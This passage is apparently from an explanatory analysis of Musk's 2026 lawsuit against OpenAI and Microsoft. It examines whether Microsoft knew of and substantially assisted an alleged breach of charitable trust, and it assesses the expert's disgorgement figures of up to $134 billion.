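Musk also had evidence that Microsoft knew OpenAI was a nonprofit and that he had helped fund it. A Microsoft slide deck from August 2016 described OpenAI as a nonprofit research company, repeated its stated aim of benefiting humanity without needing to make money, and listed Musk as a founder and co-chair. Microsoft executives also knew that he was a major donor.

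In February 2022, between its second and third large investments, Microsoft received plans from Altman to restructure OpenAI because its "unusual structure", a nonprofit in control of a company, was causing difficulties as the organization became more commercial. One objective was to remove the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". Private benefit is a term from American tax law, under which a charity that serves private interests too much can lose its tax exemption.

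This is probably Musk's best document, although Scott's email got more attention. It showed Microsoft that OpenAI's leaders saw a legal problem in running a business of this kind under a charity, and that one of their solutions was to remove the charity's control. Eleven months later, Microsoft agreed to invest another $10 billion. But the risk described in the document arose under tax law, which is different from a duty to a donor. OpenAI was also telling Microsoft that it wanted to reduce the risk, which a partner would not expect to hear from someone planning a breach. And OpenAI did not carry out this part of the plan in that form. When it restructured in 2025, the nonprofit kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

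### Microsoft's evidence

Microsoft relied first on warranties (formal assurances) in its contracts that the deals breached no obligation to a third party. In 2019 and 2021, both the nonprofit and the for-profit partnership gave these warranties and also warranted that they had the legal power to make the deal.

Such warranties are common in large deals, and Microsoft would probably have asked for them whether or not it was worried about donors. They would not protect a company that knew they were false, just as the lender in the example could not rely on the charity's promise that all was well if she had read the deed. But they are still evidence for Microsoft, because the organisation that knew most about Musk's gifts told it in writing, more than once, that nobody's rights prevented a deal.

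Microsoft also pointed to OpenAI's 2016 application to the Internal Revenue Service for tax exemption, in which OpenAI disclosed no agreement with Musk. This is weaker evidence than the warranties, because OpenAI applied before the arguments of 2017 and a donor can create a charitable trust without signing a formal agreement with the charity. Finally, Microsoft argued that no witness had testified in a deposition (questioning under oath before trial) that anyone had told Microsoft about duties to Musk. Gonzalez Rogers acknowledged that there might be no such testimony.

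She held that this evidence contradicted Musk's account but did not negate the documents supporting it, so the claim had to go to trial. The Scott email can mean that he knew OpenAI was about to betray its donors, or that he was wondering aloud. A judge cannot choose between two reasonable readings at summary judgment. She found a factual dispute over whether Microsoft "knew or must have known" that its investments assisted the breach Musk alleged. She did not find that Microsoft had known of a breach, or that one had occurred.

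Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) reported that Microsoft's representatives did not respond to a request for comment on the ruling.

### Microsoft says little

Microsoft's lead lawyer, Russell Cohen, told the jury in his opening statement on 28 April that Musk had to prove that there was a charitable trust, that OpenAI had breached it, that Microsoft knew of the breach, and that Microsoft had substantially participated in it. He said Microsoft had done extensive checks before investing and did not know that Musk attached what Cohen called a "Forever Nonprofit" condition to his gifts, according to Local News Matters, a news site covering the San Francisco Bay Area. He added that most of the events Musk complained about had happened before Microsoft became involved.

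After that, Microsoft said as little as it could. Piedmont Exedra described Microsoft's lawyers "popping up from time to time" to remind jurors that the company had nothing to do with much of the fight between Musk and Altman. In Litigation Daily's *Litigators of the Week* (2026), an interview with the winning lawyers published four days after the verdict, Cohen said Microsoft had only two relevant questions about OpenAI's founding and Musk's departure: "Was Microsoft involved in that?" and "Did you ever tell Microsoft about that?"

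This was sensible because Musk had to prove that a trust existed, that OpenAI had breached it, and that Microsoft knew of the breach, and Microsoft could win if he failed to prove any one of these. OpenAI was already arguing at length that there was no trust. If Microsoft had joined the argument about what the founders promised each other in 2017, it would have looked as if it knew a lot about those promises.

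Cohen also kept his cross-examination of Musk short. Musk confirmed that he had written the September 2020 post criticising Microsoft's position at OpenAI and had believed it at the time, according to Local News Matters' *The fight gets underway*, and Cohen then sat down. Cohen mainly wanted evidence that Musk had sued too late. But Musk also testified that Altman had reassured him after the post that OpenAI was still "on mission", and that he himself did not conclude until early 2023 that anyone had stolen the charity.

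That testimony made it harder for Musk to show that Microsoft knew of a breach. If one of OpenAI's founders, who said he had set the conditions himself, could not tell in 2020 that OpenAI was breaking them, the jury might wonder how Microsoft could have known. Musk could reasonably answer that Microsoft had seen more. Gonzalez Rogers had found no evidence that Altman told Musk the details of the profit cap or of the transfer of almost all the charity's assets. Microsoft had negotiated its own share of the profits and, according to Piedmont Exedra, had obtained the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI.

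Microsoft told the jury that Musk had known enough to sue by 2020 and that Microsoft itself had known of no breach. These positions are compatible because the law applies a different standard of knowledge to each side. The time limit on Musk's claim could start when he should have discovered the wrong, but Microsoft was liable only if it actually knew of it.

### Nadella's testimony

Satya Nadella testified for two and a half hours on 11 May. Jay Jurata, another of Microsoft's lawyers, asked him whether Musk had contacted him to object to the 2019 investment announcement, the 2020 licence to GPT-3 or the $10 billion investment of 2023. Nadella said no each time, and added that he and Musk had each other's phone numbers, GeekWire reported.

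Nadella's testimony shows only that Musk did not object to him directly. A jury could reasonably find it persuasive, because Musk is known for voicing his objections, and a donor who believed that Microsoft was helping someone break his conditions could easily have told its chief executive. But Musk had objected to the GPT-3 licence in public, and the notes from October 2020 indicate that Nadella knew about his complaint within weeks. The testimony also does not establish what Microsoft had learned from OpenAI.

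Microsoft's law firm later described the testimony more boldly, announcing that Nadella had "confirmed that no conditions were ever placed on Musk's donations" (Dechert, 2026). Nadella could hardly have confirmed that, since he took no part in Musk's dealings with OpenAI when Musk made the donations. Jurata was more modest in the interview with Litigation Daily, saying Nadella had explained that nobody ever told Microsoft its partnership breached Musk's supposed conditions.

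Steven Molo, Musk's lead trial lawyer, cross-examined Nadella and tried to show that the charity had become a shell and that Nadella could see it. Nadella acknowledged that he knew of no full-time employees at the nonprofit before March 2026, or of any grants, research or open-source technology it had produced. Anyone who knew that the charity was supposed to develop AI for the public might well have noticed that it had no staff. But Nadella also said the partnership had created "one of the largest nonprofits in the world", and he could have thought, rightly or wrongly, that the for-profit company was doing the charity's work. Piedmont Exedra reported that he regarded the money and computing Microsoft gave OpenAI as integral to the nonprofit's mission.

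Molo also produced an email from April 2022 in which Nadella wrote that he did not want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. (IBM had given Microsoft its start by using Microsoft's software in early personal computers, and Microsoft later overtook it.) The email is good evidence of why Microsoft wanted rights to OpenAI's technology. It does little to prove that Microsoft knew of a breach of trust, because an investor who believed the deal was proper would have had the same fear.

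### Scott explains his email

Scott testified about the 2018 email on 13 May. According to GeekWire, he said he had been asking whether OpenAI had standing to pursue the plans it was pitching, not raising bigger questions about its mission. Microsoft and OpenAI were both behind Google in AI, OpenAI had recently moved from Microsoft's cloud to Google's, and he was afraid the talks would be "a big distraction". He said the donor he had in mind was his friend Reid Hoffman, the Microsoft director, not Musk.

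Scott said he got an answer about Hoffman later that year, over dinner in Menlo Park with Altman and Craig Mundie, a retired Microsoft executive. He learned that Hoffman was both investing in OpenAI's new for-profit company and involved with the nonprofit's board. He also heard about the capped-profit structure, which he called "surprising and interesting" and had never seen before.

If Scott was telling the truth, he had wondered whether Hoffman, an important donor, knew about OpenAI's commercial plans, and then learned that Hoffman was investing his own money in them. That would have been a good reason to stop worrying. But Scott had written about "donors" in the plural, and he could not tell from Hoffman's approval what Musk or anyone else had agreed to. Scott's explanation also gave Musk's side a possible argument, because asking whether a charity has standing to start a business means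 asking whether it is allowed to, which is close to the question in the lawsuit.

One of Musk's lawyers then challenged Scott's claim that he did not know in March 2018 whether OpenAI was releasing its technology as open source. The lawyer showed him an earlier email in which Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientist, wrote that OpenAI had "been sharing their work openly, per their basic tenet". Scott confirmed that he had received it. His claim was also hard to reconcile with his own email, which contrasted the "open effort" that donors had funded with a "closed" business. The exchange damaged his credibility, but it established only that he knew about OpenAI's policy of openness, not that he thought the policy was legally binding.

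*Microsoft Exec Backed OpenAI Deal Amid Concerns, Jury Told* (Atkins, 2026) summarised the testimony less favourably to Microsoft. It reported that Scott had proposed a major investment to keep Microsoft competitive, despite his initial concerns about whether the donors had agreed to the for-profit partnership. Musk's lawyers likewise argued that Microsoft went ahead after its own technology chief had raised concerns.

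### How much Microsoft checked

Microsoft answered that it had looked for problems and found none. Scott testified that the company had to do "a substantial amount of diligence" on technical, financial, legal and governance matters before investing. Michael Wetter, who worked on Microsoft's acquisitions and investments, testified that this normal process had turned up "no conditions related to Elon Musk".

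Musk's lawyer asked Scott whether Microsoft had specifically checked that the deal complied with nonprofit law. Scott said he did not know, because others had handled the legal work. This would be an obvious thing for a company to check before investing $1 billion in a charity's subsidiary, and Microsoft had made its careful preparation central to its defence. Even so, a failure to check would mostly be evidence of what Microsoft should have known, rather than what it did know. The trustee in *Casey* had accused the banks of wilfully ignoring clearly criminal activity, and his complaint was still insufficient.

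Musk inferred in his complaint that Microsoft must have read OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, and Microsoft's claim to have been thorough also supported this inference. Microsoft could not easily claim to have been diligent while being unaware of OpenAI's most basic document.

Musk had no expert witness to tell the jury how a responsible investor in a charity's subsidiary should behave. Before trial, Microsoft asked the court to bar one of his experts, David Schizer, from testifying about Microsoft's conduct, and Musk conceded that he did not plan to ask Schizer about it. Gonzalez Rogers granted the request in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Musk therefore had to prove Microsoft's knowledge mostly from the company's own documents and from witnesses who had strong reason to interpret those documents innocently.

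### When the breach happened

Musk also changed what Microsoft needed to have known. Before the trial, he argued that all of Microsoft's investments had helped OpenAI break its duties, and the judge left the jury to decide which of them, if any, had caused harm. In his closing argument on 14 May, Molo said that the 2019 and 2021 deals were not objectionable, because they capped Microsoft's returns and involved amounts Musk considered appropriate. He said the 2023 deal, which was larger and gave Microsoft wider rights to the technology, amounted to "stealing the charity", Local News Matters reported.

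Molo's explanation for why Musk had not sued earlier weakened his evidence that Microsoft knew of a breach. If nothing was wrong until 2023, Scott was not describing a breach in 2018, and Nadella was not worrying about one in October 2020. At most, the early documents could prove that Microsoft understood what the donors expected, and later helped OpenAI go beyond it. On this version of events, the February 2022 restructuring plan was more useful evidence, because Microsoft received it shortly before the deal that Musk objected to.

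### Knowing about the charity and knowing of a breach

Cohen told jurors at the beginning of the trial that Microsoft did not know of any conditions on Musk's donations. In closing, he went further and argued that there were none: "Now you know why. Because they do not exist." He also reminded jurors that they had heard little from Microsoft, Courthouse News reported. "I think you all know why that is," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026).

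The strength of this defence depends on where the terms of the trust came from. If Musk had set them in conversations and emails with Altman and Brockman, Microsoft was very likely telling the truth, because no reported testimony or document shows anyone passing those terms on to Microsoft. But Molo told the jury that the certificate of incorporation and the mission statement on OpenAI's website had created the trust. On that theory, Microsoft did not need anyone to tell it the terms, and it certainly knew about the mission, since its staff had copied it into their slides in 2016.

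The looseness of the public terms weakens Molo's theory. The open-source clause left OpenAI a lot of discretion, and a charity can own a business without being organised for private gain. Microsoft could have read the whole certificate and honestly believed that a capped-profit company under the nonprofit's control complied with it, especially since OpenAI had warranted that it was breaking no obligation. A breach of the stricter terms Musk said he had set would have been easier to recognise, but Microsoft said nobody had told it about those terms.

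Musk's side could fairly reply that people who help with a breach of trust rarely write it down, and that the law does not require them to know its legal name. Under *Casey*, a bank that knows its customers are stealing from their company and helps them launder the money is liable, even if no one at the bank has thought about fiduciary duty. But everyone knows that officers may not steal from their company. It is a hard question whether a research charity may move its staff and inventions into a company it controls and sell investors a share of the profits. In March 2025, Gonzalez Rogers called it "a toss-up" whether Musk's emails had created a trust or contract at all. It is difficult to say that Microsoft knew the answer in 2019, or even in January 2023.

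Musk had enough evidence to justify asking a jury whether Microsoft knew of a breach of trust, but Microsoft had the stronger argument. Musk proved that Microsoft's executives knew OpenAI was a charity, knew he had given it a lot of money, and at times thought that he or other donors might object to what it was becoming. He had much less evidence that they knew OpenAI was breaking a binding obligation. His strongest evidence of that involved the plan to take away the nonprofit's control, but the stated concern about the plan was tax law. The jurors never reached the question about Microsoft because they found that Musk had sued OpenAI too late, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*.

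## Whether Microsoft's money and computing helped a breach

Musk also had to prove that Microsoft gave OpenAI substantial assistance or encouragement in breaching the trust. Microsoft had not contested this at summary judgment, so the two sides first argued about it in front of the jury. Neither the jury nor Gonzalez Rogers decided the question. As Chakraborty explains in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits*, the verdict form instructed jurors to skip the questions about Microsoft if they found that both claims against OpenAI were filed too late.

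### What counts as substantial assistance

The banks in *Casey* said they had only carried out ordinary transactions for a customer. Several federal courts had held that such transactions are never substantial assistance, even if the bank knows the customer is doing something wrong. Others disagreed, including one in Tennessee that thought a reasonable jury could find that a bank had helped by giving instant credit and allowing overdrafts on an escrow account, which holds money for other people. Ikola found no California case on the point and relied on common sense. He held that even "ordinary business transactions" can be enough if the bank actually knew the transactions were helping the customer commit a specific wrong.

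Under California law, therefore, even an ordinary transaction can be substantial assistance. A loan that would otherwise be innocent can qualify if the lender knows what it is for. In the free clinic example, the bank could be liable even if its loan officer did nothing unusual.

The help must also have contributed to the harm. In *Nasrawi v. Buck Consultants* (2014), a California appeal court required the defendant's conduct to be "a substantial factor in causing harm to plaintiff", according to the legal research service Alexi.

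The investment bank Lehman Brothers met this test in *In re First Alliance Mortgage Company* (Clifton, 2006). First Alliance trained its sales staff to hide large fees from borrowers, many of them elderly. Lehman investigated the company in 1995, learned that others had accused it of fraud, and began lending to it the next year. By the end of 1998, First Alliance's other main lenders had pulled out. Lehman then provided a $150 million credit line and became the only firm financing the company's new mortgages. A jury found Lehman liable for aiding and abetting fraud and responsible for 10% of the borrowers' $50.9 million in damages. The federal appeals court upheld the finding of liability but sent the award back for recalculation.

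Lehman had done what such lenders normally do. The American Bankruptcy Institute's *Pinning the Tail on the Lenders* noted with some sarcasm that the trial court both found that Lehman had substantially assisted the fraud and described Lehman's activities as "arm's-length, in the ordinary course of business".

Microsoft resembled Lehman in that it was OpenAI's largest investor and, for years, its exclusive supplier of cloud computing. But First Alliance made its money from deceptive loans, so Lehman's credit paid directly for the fraud. OpenAI used Microsoft's money and computers to develop AI, which was the charity's purpose. To show that Microsoft had assisted a breach, Musk had to explain how paying for this work differed from supporting the charity.

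### Musk's argument

Musk argued that OpenAI held its assets on trust for developing safe, open AI that would benefit the public. He argued that OpenAI broke the trust when it put those assets into a profit-making business and licensed its technology exclusively to Microsoft, and that Microsoft's capital, computing and commercial deals made this possible. In his closing argument, Molo said the $13 billion Microsoft invested between 2019 and 2023 had enabled Altman and Brockman to enrich themselves while failing to open-source the technology or prioritise safety, Bloomberg reported.

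OpenAI denied that there was a trust, and the jury instructions may have helped it by using a narrower example. In January, Gonzalez Rogers's hospital example was a gift for medical research, but in the jury instructions it was a gift for research "on a particular disease", according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman week 3 analysis* (2026). Developing safe, open AI for humanity sounds more like medical research in general than research on one disease.

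Musk also needed the trust to cover what OpenAI had moved into the business. He gave $38 million, less than a third of the charity's donations, and about a third of his money went to rent. A trust over those gifts would not obviously extend to everything OpenAI had invented. Molo's theory that the certificate of incorporation created the trust would help, because the certificate governed all of the charity's property. But a purpose broad enough to cover everything a charity owns looks a lot like the charity's general purposes, which is what OpenAI said Musk's gifts were for.

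### Whether the mission needed the money

OpenAI also denied that commercial deals were a breach. Its lawyer Sarah Eddy told Litigation Daily that pursuing the mission "would not be feasible" without for-profit partnerships and structures, which Musk called stealing.

The best evidence that the technology needed substantial capital came from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist. Gonzalez Rogers asked him whether it could have become powerful without that money. "It's the difference between an ant and a cat," he replied, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*. He added, "If there is no funding, there is no big computer." Musk could not easily disagree, because he had told his co-founders that they would need billions. Eddy also showed the jury exhibits indicating that Musk had no objection to raising as much as $10 billion,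 the size of Microsoft's 2023 investment.

OpenAI pointed out that the partnership had left its charity with a stake worth about $200 billion. Molo answered that robbing a bank of $1 million is no less a crime because you left $100 million behind, and he asked how much more the charity might have had without the breach. That is a fair question about how OpenAI divided the gains. But the bank in his analogy had its money before the robbery, whereas OpenAI argued that most of the charity's wealth would not have existed without outside investors.

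OpenAI's need for money doesn't fully answer Musk's complaint about openness, because a charity that needs an investor can still give that investor something it has no right to give. OpenAI could say that it accepted a year in which it could not open-source one of its models in exchange for computing, and its certificate allowed that trade. But that would not help if Musk had attached stricter terms to his gifts.

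Molo also used Brockman's fortune to illustrate the breach. He reminded jurors that Brockman had promised the charity $100,000 and never given it, and that his stake in the business was now worth $30 billion. This is strong evidence that the business enriched insiders, but weaker evidence against Microsoft. OpenAI granted Brockman his stake, and Microsoft's investment helped raise its value along with that of every other shareholder's stake, including the charity's.

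### Whether Microsoft made it possible

Microsoft said that it became involved too late to have helped a breach. Cohen told Litigation Daily that the company became involved only after Musk "abandoned OpenAI, leaving it in need of massive amounts of compute and capital". This oversimplifies the timeline, because Microsoft was already supplying OpenAI with discounted computing when Musk was co-chair.

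Microsoft's position was stronger on the creation of the for-profit company. OpenAI formed the company in 2018 and raised money for it before Microsoft invested. In March 2019 Altman wrote to Musk that "Reid and Vinod" (evidently Reid Hoffman and the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla) had led the first round, according to the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. So OpenAI did not need Microsoft's help to create a for-profit arm, although it may well have needed that help to turn the arm into a large business.

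Cohen told the jury that Microsoft had been creating success, not helping with a breach of trust. He described a "virtuous cycle" in which Microsoft's money led to better technology, which created demand for more money. He said Microsoft had spent or would spend $100 billion to meet its commitments to OpenAI. He also borrowed Sutskever's line, showing jurors a picture of a tiny ant and a very large cat, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*.

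This helped present Microsoft as a responsible partner, but it largely conceded that Microsoft's help had been substantial. GeekWire reported that Nadella, too, described OpenAI as a fledgling lab that nobody else was willing to fund. After telling the jury how much OpenAI had depended on it, Microsoft could not easily argue that its money made little difference because someone else would have provided it. Its defence on assistance therefore depended on whether what it had helped OpenAI do was a breach at all.

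### Microsoft's influence over OpenAI

Musk's lawyers also tried to show that Microsoft had gained power over OpenAI. Evidence of control would have supported their claim that OpenAI was now serving Microsoft instead of the public. They did not have to prove control, however, because a lender or supplier can assist a breach without running the company that commits it.

According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI* (2026), Nadella testified that the agreement gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's intellectual property, not control of the company. He said Microsoft wanted those rights because it bore the risk. It could not build one supercomputer for itself and another for OpenAI, so it had diverted scarce computing from its own AI teams and was "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". His account makes the licence look more like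 insurance than a takeover and gives a plausible reason for wanting it, but does not establish that OpenAI was free to grant those rights.

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Altman without telling Nadella first. Nadella testified that he was "pretty surprised, to say the least" and thought the board should have contacted its "largest investor and strategic partner". He called the board's handling of the firing "amateur city". The lack of warning is evidence against the idea that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, since a company in control would expect to be told before the chief executive was fired.

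But Microsoft had a lot of influence over what happened next. It offered jobs to Altman and Brockman, partly to keep them from joining Google or starting a competitor. "We wanted to hang on to the band," Nadella said. Almost all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to resign, and within days the board took Altman back. Three of the four directors who had voted to fire him left. Microsoft's job offer strengthened Altman's position, but the resignation threats alone might have been enough to bring him back.

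Jurors also saw texts in which Altman, Nadella, Scott and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, discussed who should join the new board. Scott opposed Diane Greene, the former head of Google's cloud business, with a "strong, strong no", as GeekWire's *Strong, strong no* reported. Nadella testified that he opposed Greene and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director, because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors. He had also suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation, who joined the board in March 2024. Nadella said that Altman and other insiders had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it.

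These texts are better evidence for Musk than Nadella's remark that Microsoft was below, above and around OpenAI, which Musk's lawyers emphasized more. Nadella explained that he meant the technology and Microsoft's ability to carry on if OpenAI collapsed. That fits the circumstances, since he was trying to reassure customers at the time. The texts are harder to explain innocently, because Nadella objected to two possible directors on the basis of Microsoft's competitive interests, when the board's job was to protect the charity's mission.

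Even so, influence over appointments is different from the power to make them. According to *After being blindsided by Sam Altman firing, Satya Nadella vows OpenAI governance changes* (Jones, 2023), Nadella signalled during the crisis that Microsoft would take a larger part in OpenAI's governance. Nine days later, *OpenAI's ongoing uncertainty is a gift to the company's rivals* (Meyer, 2023) relayed reports that neither Microsoft nor any other investor would get a seat on the enlarged board. Microsoft settled for a non-voting observer.

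Cohen called Altman's firing a distraction, and on the question of assistance he was mostly right. Altman was fired in November, ten months after the January deal that Musk said was the breach, so any influence Microsoft had on OpenAI's board then could not have helped OpenAI sign the deal.

### Which investments could count

The 2016 computing deal could not count as help with the breach Musk alleged, because Microsoft made it with the charity before the for-profit company existed.

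Microsoft's investment of late 2024 and the 2025 restructuring came too late to support the claim, because Musk had already sued OpenAI. Gonzalez Rogers limited lawyers' questions about the restructuring for that reason. The timing was awkward for Musk. Molo had contrasted the 2023 deal with earlier ones that capped Microsoft's returns, but the 2023 deal also had a cap, and OpenAI removed the caps only in the restructuring.

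If the breach was moving the charity's staff and inventions into a business, the 2019 and 2021 investments are the most obvious ways Microsoft could have helped. But Molo had told the jury that those investments were acceptable, since treating them as breaches would have made it harder to argue that Musk had sued in time.

That left the $10 billion investment of January 2023. OpenAI had long since moved its staff and technology, so the new money could not have helped with the move. Molo had to argue that the deal's terms made it a breach in itself. He quoted a text in which Musk called it "a bait and switch", according to Courthouse News' *Rhetoric, accusations pepper close of Musk-Altman courtroom slugfest*. If Molo was right, Musk could easily have proved substantial assistance, because OpenAI could not have made the deal without Microsoft. Microsoft would have had to persuade the jury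 that the deal was proper, or that Microsoft did not know it was improper.

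## What Musk asked the court to take from Microsoft

On 16 January 2026, the day after Gonzalez Rogers sent the case to trial, Musk told the court he wanted between $79 billion and $134 billion from OpenAI and Microsoft together, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Seeks Up to $134 Billion Damages From OpenAI, Microsoft* (2026). ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *The Trial of the Century* (2026) puts Microsoft's part at $13.30 billion to $25.06 billion and OpenAI's at $65.50 billion to $109.43 billion.

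Musk had given OpenAI about $38 million. He could ask for so much more because he wanted the defendants' profits, not his money back.

### Disgorgement

Damages normally compensate a plaintiff for what he has lost, while disgorgement is an order to give up gains made through a wrong, whatever the plaintiff lost. Suppose the building the donor gave to the free clinic was worth $2 million, and the lender knowingly helped turn the clinic into a private practice and made $5 million from the deal. The donor lost at most $2 million, but a court that orders disgorgement can take the lender's $5 million.

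In *Pretrial Order No. 2*, issued by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California on 25 March, Gonzalez Rogers defined the amount a defendant must give up as the "net increase in the assets of the wrongdoer" that the wrong produced. A defendant can therefore subtract its costs and keep any gain that came from something else. She relied on *American Master Lease v. Idanta Partners*, a 2014 California appeal decision. Investors in that case had bought stock in a company whose founders violated their fiduciary duties to the plaintiff. The investors had aided the breach, and the court held that they could be made to give up their profit on the stock. The precedent fitted Microsoft well because it also owned part of a company whose founders had allegedly broken a trust.

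### How Musk's expert calculated the gains

Musk's figures came from C. Paul Wazzan, a venture capitalist and an economist at the consulting firm Berkeley Research Group. OpenAI (2026) summarised his method for OpenAI in a filing that April. He multiplied the value of OpenAI's for-profit company by the nonprofit's share of it, then by the fraction of the nonprofit's value that he credited to Musk.

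Engadget's *Elon Musk is looking for a $134 billion payout from OpenAI* gave OpenAI's value as $500 billion. The nonprofit's share was 26.2%, or $131 billion, and Wazzan credited Musk with 50% to 75% of that. Half of $131 billion is $65.5 billion, the lower figure in Musk's filing. But three quarters is about $98 billion, so Wazzan must have valued the nonprofit's share at about $146 billion to reach his upper figure of $109.43 billion.

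For Microsoft, Wazzan started with its share of the for-profit company's value. He attributed 26.2% of that to the nonprofit, and the same 50% to 75% of the nonprofit's portion to Musk. If he used 26.2% throughout, his results imply that Microsoft gained roughly $102 billion to $128 billion. That is less than the $135 billion its stake was worth, as one would expect if he subtracted costs.

Musk was asking for roughly 10% to 19% of the value of Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. The low end of that range was close to the $13.75 billion Microsoft had invested, and the high end was nearly twice that.

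### Whether Musk was responsible for half of OpenAI's charity

The result depended heavily on the 50% to 75% range, which Wazzan based on four factors: Musk's share of the donations before he left in 2018, the stake he would have received in a company the founders discussed in 2017, his stake in xAI, and his contributions other than money.

OpenAI and Microsoft challenged all four opinions in *Defendants’ Reply in Support of Motion to Exclude Opinions 3 Through 6* (2026). Musk said he had provided roughly 60% of the nonprofit's "seed funding", but he gave less than 30% of its donations between 2016 and 2020. Wazzan gave more weight to the early donations because he thought they mattered more to OpenAI's success. That is reasonable for a startup, but when the defence lawyers asked when OpenAI had become "established" enough for later money to matter less, he answered that it was "sort of a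 continuum".

The 2017 stake is weaker evidence. It came from a draft ownership table that assumed Musk would invest $100 million in the new company and become much more involved. He did neither, and the founders never agreed on the split. The stake in xAI has even less to do with OpenAI. Wazzan listed Musk's stakes in five companies in his report but used only the largest, which was in xAI.

Musk's other contributions included recruiting, business introductions and advice. These could have been worth a lot, especially if he persuaded Sutskever to join, but Wazzan did not estimate how much of Sutskever's value to OpenAI was due to Musk. Wazzan also credited Musk with recruiting the researcher Durk Kingma, then admitted under oath that he did not know who Kingma was. When asked how much of the 50% to 75% came from money and how much from everything else, he said, "I haven't parsed it out."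 He had not calculated what Altman, Brockman or Sutskever contributed either, and said that "the other guys would reside in the piece that's left over."

These objections are convincing. Musk's early money and recruiting probably mattered a great deal to OpenAI, but Wazzan had no clear way to turn that into a percentage. Two of his factors concerned shares Musk owned or might have owned in other companies, which is a strange way to value gifts to a charity. The companies' lawyers called the method "made up" and said Musk was seeking up to 2,900 times what he had put in, according to Bloomberg Law's *Elon Musk’s Ketamine Use Can’t Be Probed in OpenAI Fraud Trial* (2026). That multiple matches the upper figure for OpenAI alone, and adding Microsoft's part would raise it to about 3,500.

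### Microsoft's objections and the March ruling

Microsoft also argued that Wazzan had counted some gains twice. Musk described the three steps as estimating everything that OpenAI and Microsoft had wrongfully gained and then isolating the part due to him, but Wazzan added a separate sum for Microsoft. The defence also said Wazzan never explained why the nonprofit's percentage should apply to Microsoft's stake.

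Microsoft also objected that Wazzan had not examined what it did. He testified that this was "not necessary" because he had assumed Microsoft was liable. Microsoft said a helper has to give up only the gains that its own help produced. It hired an economist, Jonathan Arnold, to rebut Wazzan's analysis of its gains, according to Compass Lexecon (2026), the consulting firm Arnold works with.

Gonzalez Rogers allowed Wazzan to testify. She held that someone who aids a wrong is liable for the wrong itself, so Wazzan did not have to separate the results of Microsoft's conduct from those of OpenAI's. A damages expert may also assume the defendant is liable, because other witnesses have to prove it. She thought the complaint about cherry-picked factors was a reason to give his testimony less weight, not to exclude it. She postponed the question of double counting until after the trial, noting that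 Musk could not recover the same money twice.

The ruling helped Musk less than it appeared to. At the hearing on 13 March, the judge had said of Wazzan's analysis, "Do I find it convincing? Not really". She had also said that without Wazzan "this trial is done", because Musk had no other evidence of damages, as PYMNTS's *Musk’s $134 Billion Claim in OpenAI Case Questioned by Judge* reported. She expected to set any award herself, with the jury only advising her.

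She later ruled that Musk's claim for the $134 billion was equitable, not legal, and that he could not seek punitive damages, according to Daily Journal's *Musk can't seek punitive damages in OpenAI fraud case, judge rules*. Historically, judges decided equitable claims and juries decided legal ones.

In his closing argument, Molo accepted the 2019 and 2021 deals. This created another problem for Wazzan's figure, which included Microsoft's gains from all its investments. If only the 2023 investment was wrongful, Microsoft could have argued that it should keep any part of its stake that came from the earlier ones.

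### The change of April 2026

In January, Musk asked for the money to go to him. On 7 April, three weeks before the trial, he said in the *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies* that he would not seek anything for his own benefit. He now wanted the court "to return all ill-gotten gains, including Microsoft's, to the OpenAI charity".

OpenAI called this a "legal ambush". It pointed out that at the March hearing the judge had asked whether Musk wanted the same remedy on all four of his claims against OpenAI, and his lawyer had said yes. It also argued that Musk had no right to recover money on the charity's behalf, because in May 2025 Gonzalez Rogers had dismissed the claims he brought for the charity.

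OpenAI had good reason to complain about the timing of Musk's new request, but the request suited his case better than the old one. If a trustee misuses a trust's property, the natural remedy is to restore the property to the trust, and it would have been odd for a donor who accused others of enriching themselves from a charity to take $100 billion from it. Musk also cited a California statute that lets a plaintiff with standing sue to "remedy a breach of a charitable trust", though he still had to show that he had standing.

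The change made the money sought from Microsoft more important. Wazzan had testified that "all of" the gains he calculated for OpenAI belonged to the nonprofit, so the nonprofit would have paid Musk out of its own stake under the January plan and paid itself under the April plan. The $13 billion to $25 billion from Microsoft was the only part of Wazzan's calculation that would have brought the nonprofit new money. Musk also wanted Altman and Brockman to hand over their equity, but Wazzan had not calculated their gains.

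Microsoft might have faced a larger demand. Wazzan had counted only the portion of Microsoft's gains that he credited to Musk. That limit made sense if the money was going to Musk, but there was no obvious reason to keep it if the money was going to the charity. Musk did not give a new figure for Microsoft's gains in the notice.

On 24 April, Judge Gonzalez Rogers let Musk drop his fraud claims to "streamline" the case (Mekelburg and Burnson, 2026, *Musk drops fraud claims against OpenAI, Altman ahead of trial*). His claims against OpenAI for unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust remained. The change made little difference to Microsoft, because the claim against it depended on the breach of trust. Gonzalez Rogers had also split the trial in two, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026). The jury would first advise on liability,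 and she would then decide on remedies if needed.

### $134 billion, $150 billion or $180 billion

The $134 billion figure is the top of the January range and combines $109.43 billion from OpenAI with $25.06 billion from Microsoft. Bloomberg still used it in mid-May. After the verdict, Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) and Goldman's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) put the possible award at up to $150 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026) gave $180 billion, citing CNBC.

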